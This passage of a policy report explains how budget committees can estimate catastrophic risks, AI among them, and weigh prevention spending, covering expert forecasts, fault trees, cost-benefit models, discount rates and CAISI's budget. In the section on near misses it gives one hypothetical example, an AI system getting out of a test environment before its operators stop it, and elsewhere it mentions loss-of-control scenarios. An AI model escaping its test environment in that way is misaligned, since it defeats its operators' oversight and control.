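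This treatment suits gradual effects, such as growing dependence on AI systems, better than a sudden loss of control, which would be an emergency in its own right. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (UK Parliament, 2026), that the technology department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. When asked in March 2026 whether current risk modelling for the most advanced AI was adequate, a technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, described AISI's role but did not assess the modelling or estimate the risk, in an answer also published as *Artificial Intelligence* (UK Parliament, 2026). A committee could reasonably ask the department to score its loss-of-control scenarios in the same bands as floods and power cuts, even if the scores came with a warning about the evidence.

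### Asking experts for probabilities

Structured expert elicitation collects judgements in a way that limits the influence of loud or senior participants. Avin and colleagues told the Lords committee that their centre uses a version in which experts investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Typically, an organiser first defines an event that people could later recognise, such as a pathogen of artificial origin killing a million people before 2035. Each expert studies the evidence and privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate. The experts then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss why they differ and privately revise their own. The organiser combines the revised answers, often by taking the median.

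The Delphi method collects anonymous answers from experts over repeated rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study published in June 2026, asked experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. For 18 of those risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more if current trends continued.

The Delphi study's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, so its forecast does not necessarily mean mass death. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. A paper for the United Nations disaster agency sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at over 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, which is ten times the Delphi threshold for deaths and a hundred times its threshold for financial loss.

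If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of happening within five years, the chance of at least one happening in that time would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but it could be not much above 10% if they all described the same few disasters. A committee should therefore ask the experts for the overall chance as well as the separate ones.

The estimates also assume that governments and companies carry on as they are. To judge a budget request, legislators would need a second estimate that assumes the programme goes ahead, because the programme's benefit is the difference between the two.

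### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The estimates of biological risk described earlier came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) later reported that 80 were subject experts and 89 were superforecasters.

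Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their answers again. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so on such questions they rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would answer. That encourages careful thought, but it doesn't measure whether the forecasts are accurate.

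The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, according to the online reference Longterm Wiki. Months of structured debate hardly narrowed the gap. Since the participants had already seen each other's arguments, giving both groups the same briefing would probably not have led them to agree.

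These figures are now history. The forecasters made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### How accurate the forecasters were

By mid-2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

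| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The climate questions are some reason for caution about trusting the experts' higher estimate of extinction risk more. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also less accurate about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They may have expected more of new technology in general, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

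Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This was partly, the institute notes, because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. A committee would therefore do better to commission a group estimate than to rely on one witness.

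The institute's most important result for public spending is that participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on risks by 2100. Track records therefore could not show whether 3% or 0.38% was nearer the truth. More of the questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

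In November 2025 the institute launched a panel of 339 experts, whom it surveys roughly once a month for forecasts about AI. These surveys can quickly show a committee when the experts' expectations change, though they cannot verify an estimate for 2100.

### Breaking a disaster into steps

Engineers who study nuclear power stations often use fault trees. They start with the disaster and work backwards to the failures that would have to occur together, or that could each cause it alone. They then estimate the probability of each failure and combine the probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance each year that a group tries to make a dangerous virus, a 10% chance that it gets the DNA past screening and a 10% chance that it then produces a working virus. The chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1% a year.

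The method shows where money might help. Better screening that halved the second figure would halve the total. But the calculation is reliable only if its assumptions about how the steps are connected are right. A group clever enough to evade screening is probably also good at laboratory work, and if its chance of success at the last step is really 50%, the total rises fivefold. The tree also leaves out every route to disaster that nobody has thought of.

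For AI, researchers are still mostly working out which sequences of events could lead to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the route from hazard to harm for six dangers, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. Such a map can help a committee see where a proposed safeguard would act, but reliable probabilities for the steps are much harder to obtain.

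Near misses can help estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened. If a type of plant has two serious near misses a year, and the last safeguard fails once in every thousand such incidents, an accident should happen about once in 500 years. For AI, a near miss might be a system that gets out of a test environment before its operators stop it. The method depends on people reporting their failures, and a rise in the count may only mean that reporting has improved.

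The Lords committee wanted operators of essential energy services to report near misses to regulators, with a summary published each year. This proposal was in one of only two recommendations that the government did not accept. The government replied that departments already encourage operators to report significant incidents. But a near miss often causes no significant harm, so those reports may leave out the events this method needs.

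### What Congress asked for and what it got

The US Congress set a more ambitious requirement in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022. The secretary of homeland security must report to four congressional committees within a year and then every ten years. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Report Required*, the report must include expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences stated separately. It must also include separate estimates for the most worrying threats "where reasonably feasible and credible", the limits of the assessment, and a forecast of how the risk will change over ten years.

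In the U.S. Code, Congress describes a global catastrophe as an event serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", but it sets no minimum number of deaths. Two experts could therefore give different probabilities just because they imagined events of different sizes.

The department asked a research centre run by RAND, a large American policy institute, to do the analysis. RAND announced the study in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) on 31 October 2024, ten months after the legal deadline for the department's report. The study, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), was meant to inform the government's response and does not necessarily reflect the department's views. The researchers reviewed published work on six dangers: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

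The risk assessment that Congress required gives frequencies for some natural hazards. Supervolcanoes erupt on the largest scale about once in 15,000 years, which implies a chance of about 0.2% in the 30 years that Congress specified. An asteroid large enough to devastate the whole world hits about once in ten million years, which implies a chance of about three in a million over the same period. Published estimates for nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%. The assessment calls the likelihood of a catastrophe involving AI "deeply uncertain" and gives no figure, so nobody can add up the six risks to reach the total that Congress wanted.

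Willis and colleagues argued that evidence on several of the risks is so sparse that they would have little confidence in probabilities from any source, including structured elicitation. They also thought that ranking an asteroid, which astronomers can track, against AI by a single number would hide more than it revealed. For each danger, they instead asked how it might unfold, what harm it could do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is.

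The tournament results partly support them, since nobody has shown that skill at short-term forecasts carries over to forecasting extinction. But a legislature that funds or refuses a programme is acting on some view of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. Economists and philosophers who calculate what prevention is worth, such as Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, also need a probability. And without a figure, legislators may wrongly assume that the risk is low. The RAND researchers warn that low confidence in an estimate does not mean that the probability is low.

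For AI, a wide range with a plain statement of how weak the evidence is would probably have served Congress better than a single number or no number. The report's summary does roughly this for nuclear war. The ten-year cycle is also too slow for AI, since the tournament's forecasters were badly wrong about AI within three years. The next report is not due until December 2033.

### How estimates mislead

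Estimates often reach a hearing without their original caveats. An adviser might, for example, reduce the tournament's findings on AI to one average. The ordinary average of 3% and 0.38% is about 1.7%, while the geometric average, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is about 1.1%. Neither figure was either group's median. A committee should be suspicious of any percentage given without a range and the number of people who contributed to it, and should ask for each group's answers separately.

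A short time horizon can make a slow risk look negligible. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the experts' 3% chance of extinction comes to just under 0.2% in any five years, and the superforecasters' estimate comes to about 0.02%. Both would fall in the lowest likelihood band of the British register. If most of the danger lies decades ahead, the figures for the next five years would be even smaller. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has called for chronic and extreme risks to be assessed over 15 to 25 years. Legislators can spot the problem by checking what period a percentage covers and asking what the estimator expects after that period.

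People who estimate a risk may gain or lose from the estimate. Slides published as NIST's *Global perspective AI incident management risks responses and gaps* describe an exercise in which more than 270 experts rated the severity and likelihood of AI harms. The panel included staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, whose budgets depend partly on how seriously governments take those harms. It also included risk specialists from large companies, which may have to pay to comply with new rules. In Britain, a department that writes a worst-case scenario may want it severe enough to justify more money, or mild enough to make its existing plans look adequate.

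Excluding every expert with a stake in the spending would remove much of the available knowledge. A committee can instead ask who chose and paid the experts, and whether those who would benefit from the spending give different estimates from those who would not. If the two groups give similar estimates, bias is less of a concern. A legislature's own research office could make these checks before the hearing.

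### A checklist for a budget committee

An estimate put before a budget committee should contain:

- a description of the event precise enough for people to agree later whether it happened, with separate probabilities for deaths and for financial losses;
- the period it covers, the equivalent chance per year and, for slow risks, a second estimate over at least 15 years;
- the median and the full range of answers, the number of people who gave them, and separate results for groups that disagree;
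- the estimators' fields, employers and financial interests, and the name of whoever selected them;
- the main steps by which the disaster could happen, and the evidence for each;
- a statement of confidence in the estimate, kept apart from the probability itself;
- the probability with the proposed programme and without it;
- the past accuracy of the method, compared with simply extending the current trend;
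- the date of the estimate, the developments that would change it, and a few short-term predictions that the committee can check before the next budget.

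## Comparing the risk with other public needs

A legislature that knows roughly how likely a disaster is still has to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk. Governments often use cost-benefit analysis to make similar decisions about road safety and air pollution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They conclude that the US government should spend much more on preventing these catastrophes, even if it counts only the benefits to Americans alive today.

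### Putting a price on safety

Economists value safety by how much people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $7 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life for this group is therefore $7 million. This figure does not measure what any of them would pay to escape certain death.

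US agencies infer the value of a statistical life mainly from how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs, while European agencies more often use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that the federal government generally uses $10 million when it sets health, safety and environmental rules.

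Nobody earns a wage premium for exposure to a possible AI catastrophe, so these figures are based on more familiar dangers. Shulman and Thornley think the figures are probably too low for a catastrophe. American and British officials have recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths, because cancer is usually a worse way to die. Dying of famine after a nuclear war could also be worse than dying in an accident.

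### The calculation line by line

Shulman and Thornley begin with Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. The AI figure is the product of two judgements, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it would then lead to catastrophe.

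If the three dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them over a century is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% a decade, although Shulman and Thornley accept that the danger may be lower this decade than in later ones.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Since they expect the world's population to stay below nine billion until 2035, an average person would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying if one happened. An American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car crash.

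Next they estimate the cost of defences for the decade. The largest item, at $176.4 billion, would continue the biological defences in the Biden administration's 2023 budget request, such as prototype vaccines and better protective equipment. A network that searches waterways and wastewater for genetic traces of new pathogens would cost $122.4 billion. They allow up to $10 billion each for measures against nuclear war and for AI safety and governance, and $0.8 billion for enforcing the treaty against biological weapons. The total is $319.6 billion, which they raise to $400 billion to be safe.

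They then assume that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, from about 1.85% to 1.75%. The rest is arithmetic:

- A cut of 0.1 points, multiplied by 5/9, lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the transport department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
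- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, which means dividing by 1.07¹⁰, or about 1.97, the benefit is worth $646 billion today.

Officials discount later benefits because people prefer to have benefits sooner and because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere. Shulman and Thornley discount the benefits heavily by assuming the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end.

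The benefit is still about 1.6 times the cost. The package would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points (0.1 × 400/646), which is about one-thirtieth of the decade's estimated risk.

### How the verdict changes

Different assumptions give very different answers. The table compares each estimated benefit with the $400 billion cost.

| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent | Cut in risk needed to break even |
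|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million a life, 7% discount rate, 0.1-point cut | $646 billion | 1.6 | 0.06 points |
| The same, counting only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | 1.3 | 0.08 points |
| $7 million a life, 3% discount rate, 0.1-point cut | $945 billion | 2.4 | 0.04 points |
| $100,000 a healthy life-year, 7% discount rate, 0.1-point cut | $412 billion | 1.03 | 0.10 points |
| $50,000 a healthy life-year, 7% discount rate, 0.1-point cut | $206 billion | 0.5 | 0.19 points |
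| $11.8 million a life, 3% discount rate, 0.5-point cut | $8.05 trillion | 20 | 0.02 points |

Two of the rows value years in full health instead of lives, as health economists usually do. American analysts often cite $50,000 as the most a medical treatment should cost for each healthy year it adds. The package clearly fails at that limit. Shulman and Thornley object that the figure became popular in the mid-1990s, and that adjusting it for inflation and economic growth would raise it above $100,000. The package only just passes at $100,000, but they believe many of its parts would pass even at $50,000.

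The figures in the last row, which Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, raise the ratio from 1.6 to 20, about twelvefold. The larger cut in risk makes the most difference, multiplying the ratio by five, but that figure has the least evidence behind it. The higher value of life multiplies the ratio by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by 1.5.

A smaller country would also benefit less from the same spending. Ord, who commented on a draft, pointed out that Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and he thought it valued a statistical life at about a fifth as much. The benefit to Britain would then be about one twenty-fifth of the benefit to the United States. If Britain bought the whole package alone, even a benefit-cost ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8. Shulman and Thornley replied that countries could share the cost, and Ord answered that such agreements are notoriously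 hard to reach.

### Official discount rates

The 7% rate in the main calculation is once again official US guidance. In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, told them in Circular A-4 to evaluate regulations at both 3% and 7%. In 2023 it replaced these rates with 2%, declining to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. President Trump then told OMB to restore the 2003 version, in an executive order quoted in EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

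OMB (2026) issued a separate table of rates in March, which agencies use to compare leasing with buying or to find the cheapest way to reach a fixed goal. OMB states that they do not apply to cost-benefit analysis of regulations or public investment, so a committee should question any agency that uses them to show that prevention is worthwhile.

Britain is changing the discount rates that the Treasury sets in the Green Book, its manual for judging spending proposals. The February 2026 version of HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* set a rate of 3.5% above inflation. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study that the Treasury commissioned, Freeman and Groom (2026) explain that officials reached this figure by adding 0.5% for impatience, 2% because people will probably be richer later and gain less from each extra pound, and 1% for catastrophic risk.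 Health benefits had a separate rate of 1.5%.

The 1% for catastrophic risk in the discount rate is awkward for projects of this kind. It reduces the weight given to future benefits because a catastrophe might wipe them out, even when the project is meant to prevent one.

Freeman and Groom recommended a discount rate of 3% for most projects over the first 30 years, but 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, which bring the most benefit when society is worst off. They gave pandemic preparedness and defence against the largest terrorist attacks as examples. They reasoned that an extra pound is worth more to people whom a disaster has made poorer. A department would have to persuade the Treasury that its project qualified for the lower rate. A benefit of £1 billion in 30 years counts as £356 million today at 3.5%, £412 million at 3% and £640 million at 1.5%.

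In September 2026 the Treasury said it would cut the standard rate to 3%, according to a news report carried by WDEZ. EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) reports that the Treasury published its full response to the review on 28 October.

### People who do not yet exist

Shulman and Thornley deliberately exclude people not yet born from their calculation, although future people make up almost everyone whom human extinction would deprive of a life. They define a strong longtermist policy as one that treats the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. They argue that, on this premise, a government should accept enormous costs today for a minuscule cut in the risk of extinction.

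It might, for example, pay scientists in slightly dangerous fields large salaries to do something else, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. To afford this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it. They also see a moral objection to overriding what citizens want.

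They believe that governments would give up little safety by funding only the measures that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because the most effective measures already pass and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. They illustrate these diminishing returns with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then ends in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of an outbreak would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk. But if a monitoring network had already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, the same reform would remove only 0.25 points.

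Shulman and Thornley make one allowance for the distant future. They argue that a government should fund projects that would do little for most people now alive, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild society, as far as its citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending up to $1.65 billion annually. There is some precedent for counting such payments in the US Department of Justice's assessment of a rule on access to buildings, which considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do.

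#### Ord's reply

Ord agreed that most of the case for prevention can rest on people alive today, but he denied that concern for future people leads to extreme policies. Someone can believe that all people matter equally, whenever they live, and still think a government may demand only limited sacrifices. His own long-term spending target in *The Precipice* was only about 1% of the world's annual output. He also thought that elected leaders may act on moral grounds before the public agrees with them, as they did in ending slavery. In his view, "democratically infeasible" would have been a better term.

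Shulman and Thornley replied that they meant one well-known argument, which rests on the vast number of people who might live in the future. They accepted that other longtermist arguments do not lead to extremes, but said that a government cannot use them to determine how much an extra billion dollars must reduce the risk to be worth spending. They also kept the word "unacceptable" because they think it would be wrong, as well as impractical, for a government to spend far more than its citizens are willing to pay.

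A budget committee needs the kind of cut-off that Shulman and Thornley describe. But people's willingness to pay out of moral concern may be a weak basis for one, since opinions about extinction shift easily. In a survey the two cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills almost everyone rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences.

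### A much larger figure for AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones also left future generations out of his main calculation, and arrived at a far larger sum for AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models society as one typical person who divides their income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either causes extinction or does not. If *s* is the best share of income to spend on safety, then

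*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, which means spending nearly 1.8% of income.

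The full model adds diminishing returns and a part of the risk that no amount of money can remove. In the main version, the risk is 1%, spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a year's national income (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran the model ten million times with different ones. He drew the risk from a range of 0% to 2%, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the share of the risk that spending could remove from 0% to 100%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs. In 33% of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. When Jones let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP.

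Gilson reports that 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and quotes Jones saying "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Shulman and Thornley allowed about $1 billion a year for AI. Yet Jones's calculation and theirs use similar values of life and almost the same risk, since Ord's estimate of 10% a century is about 1% a decade.

The gap comes from how they treat spending. Shulman and Thornley listed particular measures and estimated their cost, while Jones assumed that extra money keeps buying extra safety along a smooth curve, without specifying what it would be spent on. His model is good evidence that society should be willing to pay a great deal if spending works, but it isn't evidence that any particular programme will work. In the main version of the model, if spending is only a fifth as effective as he assumed, the best budget is zero.

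The 8.1% figure averages the best answers under many different assumptions, and such an average is not generally the best choice for someone who does not know which assumption is true. Jones compares the results with COVID-19, when Americans gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, but he does not claim that this was the right amount.

### Weak numbers in the calculation

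Shulman and Thornley also lack evidence, such as a trial or a record of past programmes, for how much safety the money would buy. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of possible worlds that fit what is known today, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and acknowledge that they did not have space to defend the claim fully.

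Treating the package as a whole also hides large differences between its parts. Biological defences account for about 94% of the estimated cost and AI for about 3%, although AI is the largest of Ord's three risks. On the cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI would break even if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or roughly one part in 700 of the AI risk implied by Ord's estimate. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. If that were the whole danger and it were spread evenly over the period, the same money would have to remove about 3% of it. On either estimate, the AI work looks like better value than the package average, provided that the research works at all.

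The evidence for the biological defences is firmer. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a chance of 1% a year. Cutting that chance to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, and the biological part of the package would cost about $30 billion. Shulman and Thornley can therefore defend most of their spending without relying on guesses about unprecedented disasters. The margin is thin, though, and they call the cut of a fifth "easily achievable" without showing that it is.

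Cremer and Kemp object more generally that expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability, is hard to use rigorously when probabilities are low and very uncertain. They warn that writing guesses as numbers creates a false sense of certainty. Very large stakes make this worse, because they can justify action on almost any imaginable danger. Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring dangers below some threshold of plausibility.

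The problem of unlimited stakes hardly affects Shulman and Thornley, because they count only Americans and start from a risk of almost 2% a decade, but their result still depends on uncertain estimates of that risk. Suppose Ord's figures were eight times too high, which is about the gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters on AI. If the package removed the same share of the true risk, the ratio would fall from 1.6 to 0.2. An unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high, as Shulman and Thornley pointed out to Ord, but the proposals that reach a committee are often the ones with the most favourable guesses, so they are probably too optimistic on average.

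A committee can still use the break-even figure despite the uncertainty, which would remain even if no one did the calculation. Instead of arguing vaguely about catastrophe, members can ask witnesses whether this programme could plausibly cut the risk by that much.

### A place in a fixed budget

Passing a cost-benefit test shows that a project is better than doing nothing, but a committee with a fixed budget also has to ask whether it is better than the other things the money could buy.

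Health services face this problem every day. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund. For many years its usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000 for each healthy year a treatment added, and in December 2025 the government announced a rise to £25,000 to £35,000. When the budget is fixed, money for a new drug comes out of other care. The health economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that every £13,000 or so of ordinary NHS spending added one healthy year. On that estimate, a drug that adds one healthy year for £30,000 displaces care that would have added more than two.

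The Treasury's 2022 guidance, by contrast, valued a healthy year at £70,000. A project that added healthy years for £40,000 each would pass a test based on that value, even though the NHS could have produced three times as much health with the same money.

The same thing can happen to a technology-risk project. In an example with invented figures, a committee has $100 million and three proposals. One would screen DNA orders, which would cut the chance of an engineered pandemic by 0.001 percentage points. The pandemic would kill a million people in the country, so screening would save ten lives on average.

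| Project | Cost | Deaths avoided on average | Cost per death avoided | Benefit per dollar at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | $60 million | 40 | $1.5 million | 6.7 |
| Safer road junctions | $40 million | 20 | $2 million | 5 |
| DNA screening | $40 million | 10 | $4 million | 2.5 |

All three projects pass the test, but vaccination and roads use up the money. Screening would have to cut the risk by 0.002 points to match the road project. At 0.004 points, it would avoid one death per $1 million and rank first. The committee can check the road estimate against accident records, but no available method can reliably distinguish a cut of 0.001 points from one of 0.004, so the committee can't reliably rank screening against the other two projects.

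Shulman and Thornley's package faces the same hurdle. If the best other use of the money would save a life today for $2 million, the package would need to cut the risk by about 0.22 points, instead of the 0.06 at which it breaks even. Ord also noted that even if the package passes as a whole, some parts will be less effective than others, so a government that judged each part separately might fund only some of them. Shulman and Thornley agreed that a fuller analysis should deal with this, but thought every part would plausibly pass on less cautious assumptions.

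The size of a budget is partly a political choice. A legislature that finds many projects with benefits well above their costs has a reason to raise taxes or borrow more, and Shulman and Thornley are in effect arguing for a larger total. But the committee that writes one of the 12 American spending bills has to take the total as given. Shulman and Thornley also claim that their package would save lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental rules. Companies and consumers pay most of the cost of such rules, however, so relaxing them would free little money for an appropriations committee.

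Governments do not simply choose the projects with the highest benefit-cost ratios. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* rejected arbitrary pass marks and said that a ratio below one does not automatically mean poor value. Many public goods have no agreed price, and a committee comparing AI testing with prisons or weather satellites cannot rank them by deaths avoided. It can at least require the agency to name what the money would otherwise pay for.

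### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think that work on AI catastrophes takes money and attention mainly from work on harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and faked pornographic images. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, disputes the editorial.

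*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether reading about existential risk from AI changes what people worry about. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in one style, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could cause and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

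Reading about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment. All groups in that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

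This is fairly good evidence against the claim that a few alarming articles make the public forget present harms. However, the experiments measured opinions after a single sitting, so they cannot rule out an effect from years of news coverage, and they did not measure how legislators allocate money. A person can worry more about both kinds of harm, but a committee with a fixed sum for AI has to divide it between them, unless it funds work that serves both purposes, such as better methods of testing AI systems. To find out whether budgets follow the same pattern as opinions, researchers would have to compare what agencies spent on problems such as AI-enabled fraud and discrimination before and after those agencies took on catastrophic risks.

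## Choosing who pays and for how long

A legislature that wants work done on a speculative risk can vote money each year, promise it for several years, reserve a share of a larger science budget, charge the industry or leave private donors to pay. These sources differ mainly in who can stop the payments, which matters because the people doing the work have to keep that person or body satisfied. Congress funds CAISI in the usual American way, one year at a time, and is now considering a longer commitment.

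### CAISI's yearly money

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. Under the statement that accompanied the spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and "up to" $10 million on expanding its AI work through CAISI. Only the research money has a minimum, so NIST could give CAISI much less than $10 million and still follow the wording. CAISI received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

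Congress can't easily use its yearly vote to reward or punish CAISI, because the centre's $10 million was about 0.01% of the bill that contained it. A member who thought the centre was failing, or badly short of money, could hardly reject a bill that also funded the FBI and NASA. In practice, the few members who negotiate the accompanying statement control the sum.

An agency funded by a yearly vote does not always have to spend the money within the year. *H.R. 8845* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the 2027 spending bill that the House Appropriations Committee approved, would let NIST keep its research money until it is spent. In 2025 NIST had $51 million for all its AI work but committed only $38.2 million, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. It planned to commit $70 million in 2026, $14 million more than the new money Congress had provided. CAISI's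 main problem under this system is therefore not knowing next year's budget when it hires people or signs contracts.

The executive can also weaken a yearly vote by spending the money slowly or on something else. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by an advocacy group, describes growing concern in Congress about agencies that delay, redirect or fail to spend money it has provided. The Senate's draft bills for fiscal year 2027 add reporting requirements in response.

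### What a larger budget would buy

For 2027 the president requested $27 million for CAISI, an increase of $16 million over its existing $11 million. Gates and Szakal's slides give the total as $28 million, probably because they include almost $1 million of routine adjustments that the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) lists separately. CAISI's increase was the only one in NIST's request, which would cut the agency's quantum programme by $28 million and its biotechnology programme by $19 million. Together, those two programmes would lose nearly three times as much as AI testing would gain.

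NIST planned to use the increase to create 34 posts, including AI researchers and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. Most of the technical staff would earn about $144,000 or $169,000 a year. Only $5.1 million of the $16 million would go to pay and benefits in 2027, partly because NIST did not expect to fill every post all year. Most of the rest would go to research contracts, other outside services, utilities and equipment.

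NIST expected to publish eight reports on tests of advanced AI models in 2027 with the funding increase and four without it. For 2029, it expected to publish twelve with the increase and five without it. If the increase paid only for the four extra reports in 2027, each would cost about $4 million, but the money would also pay for other work.

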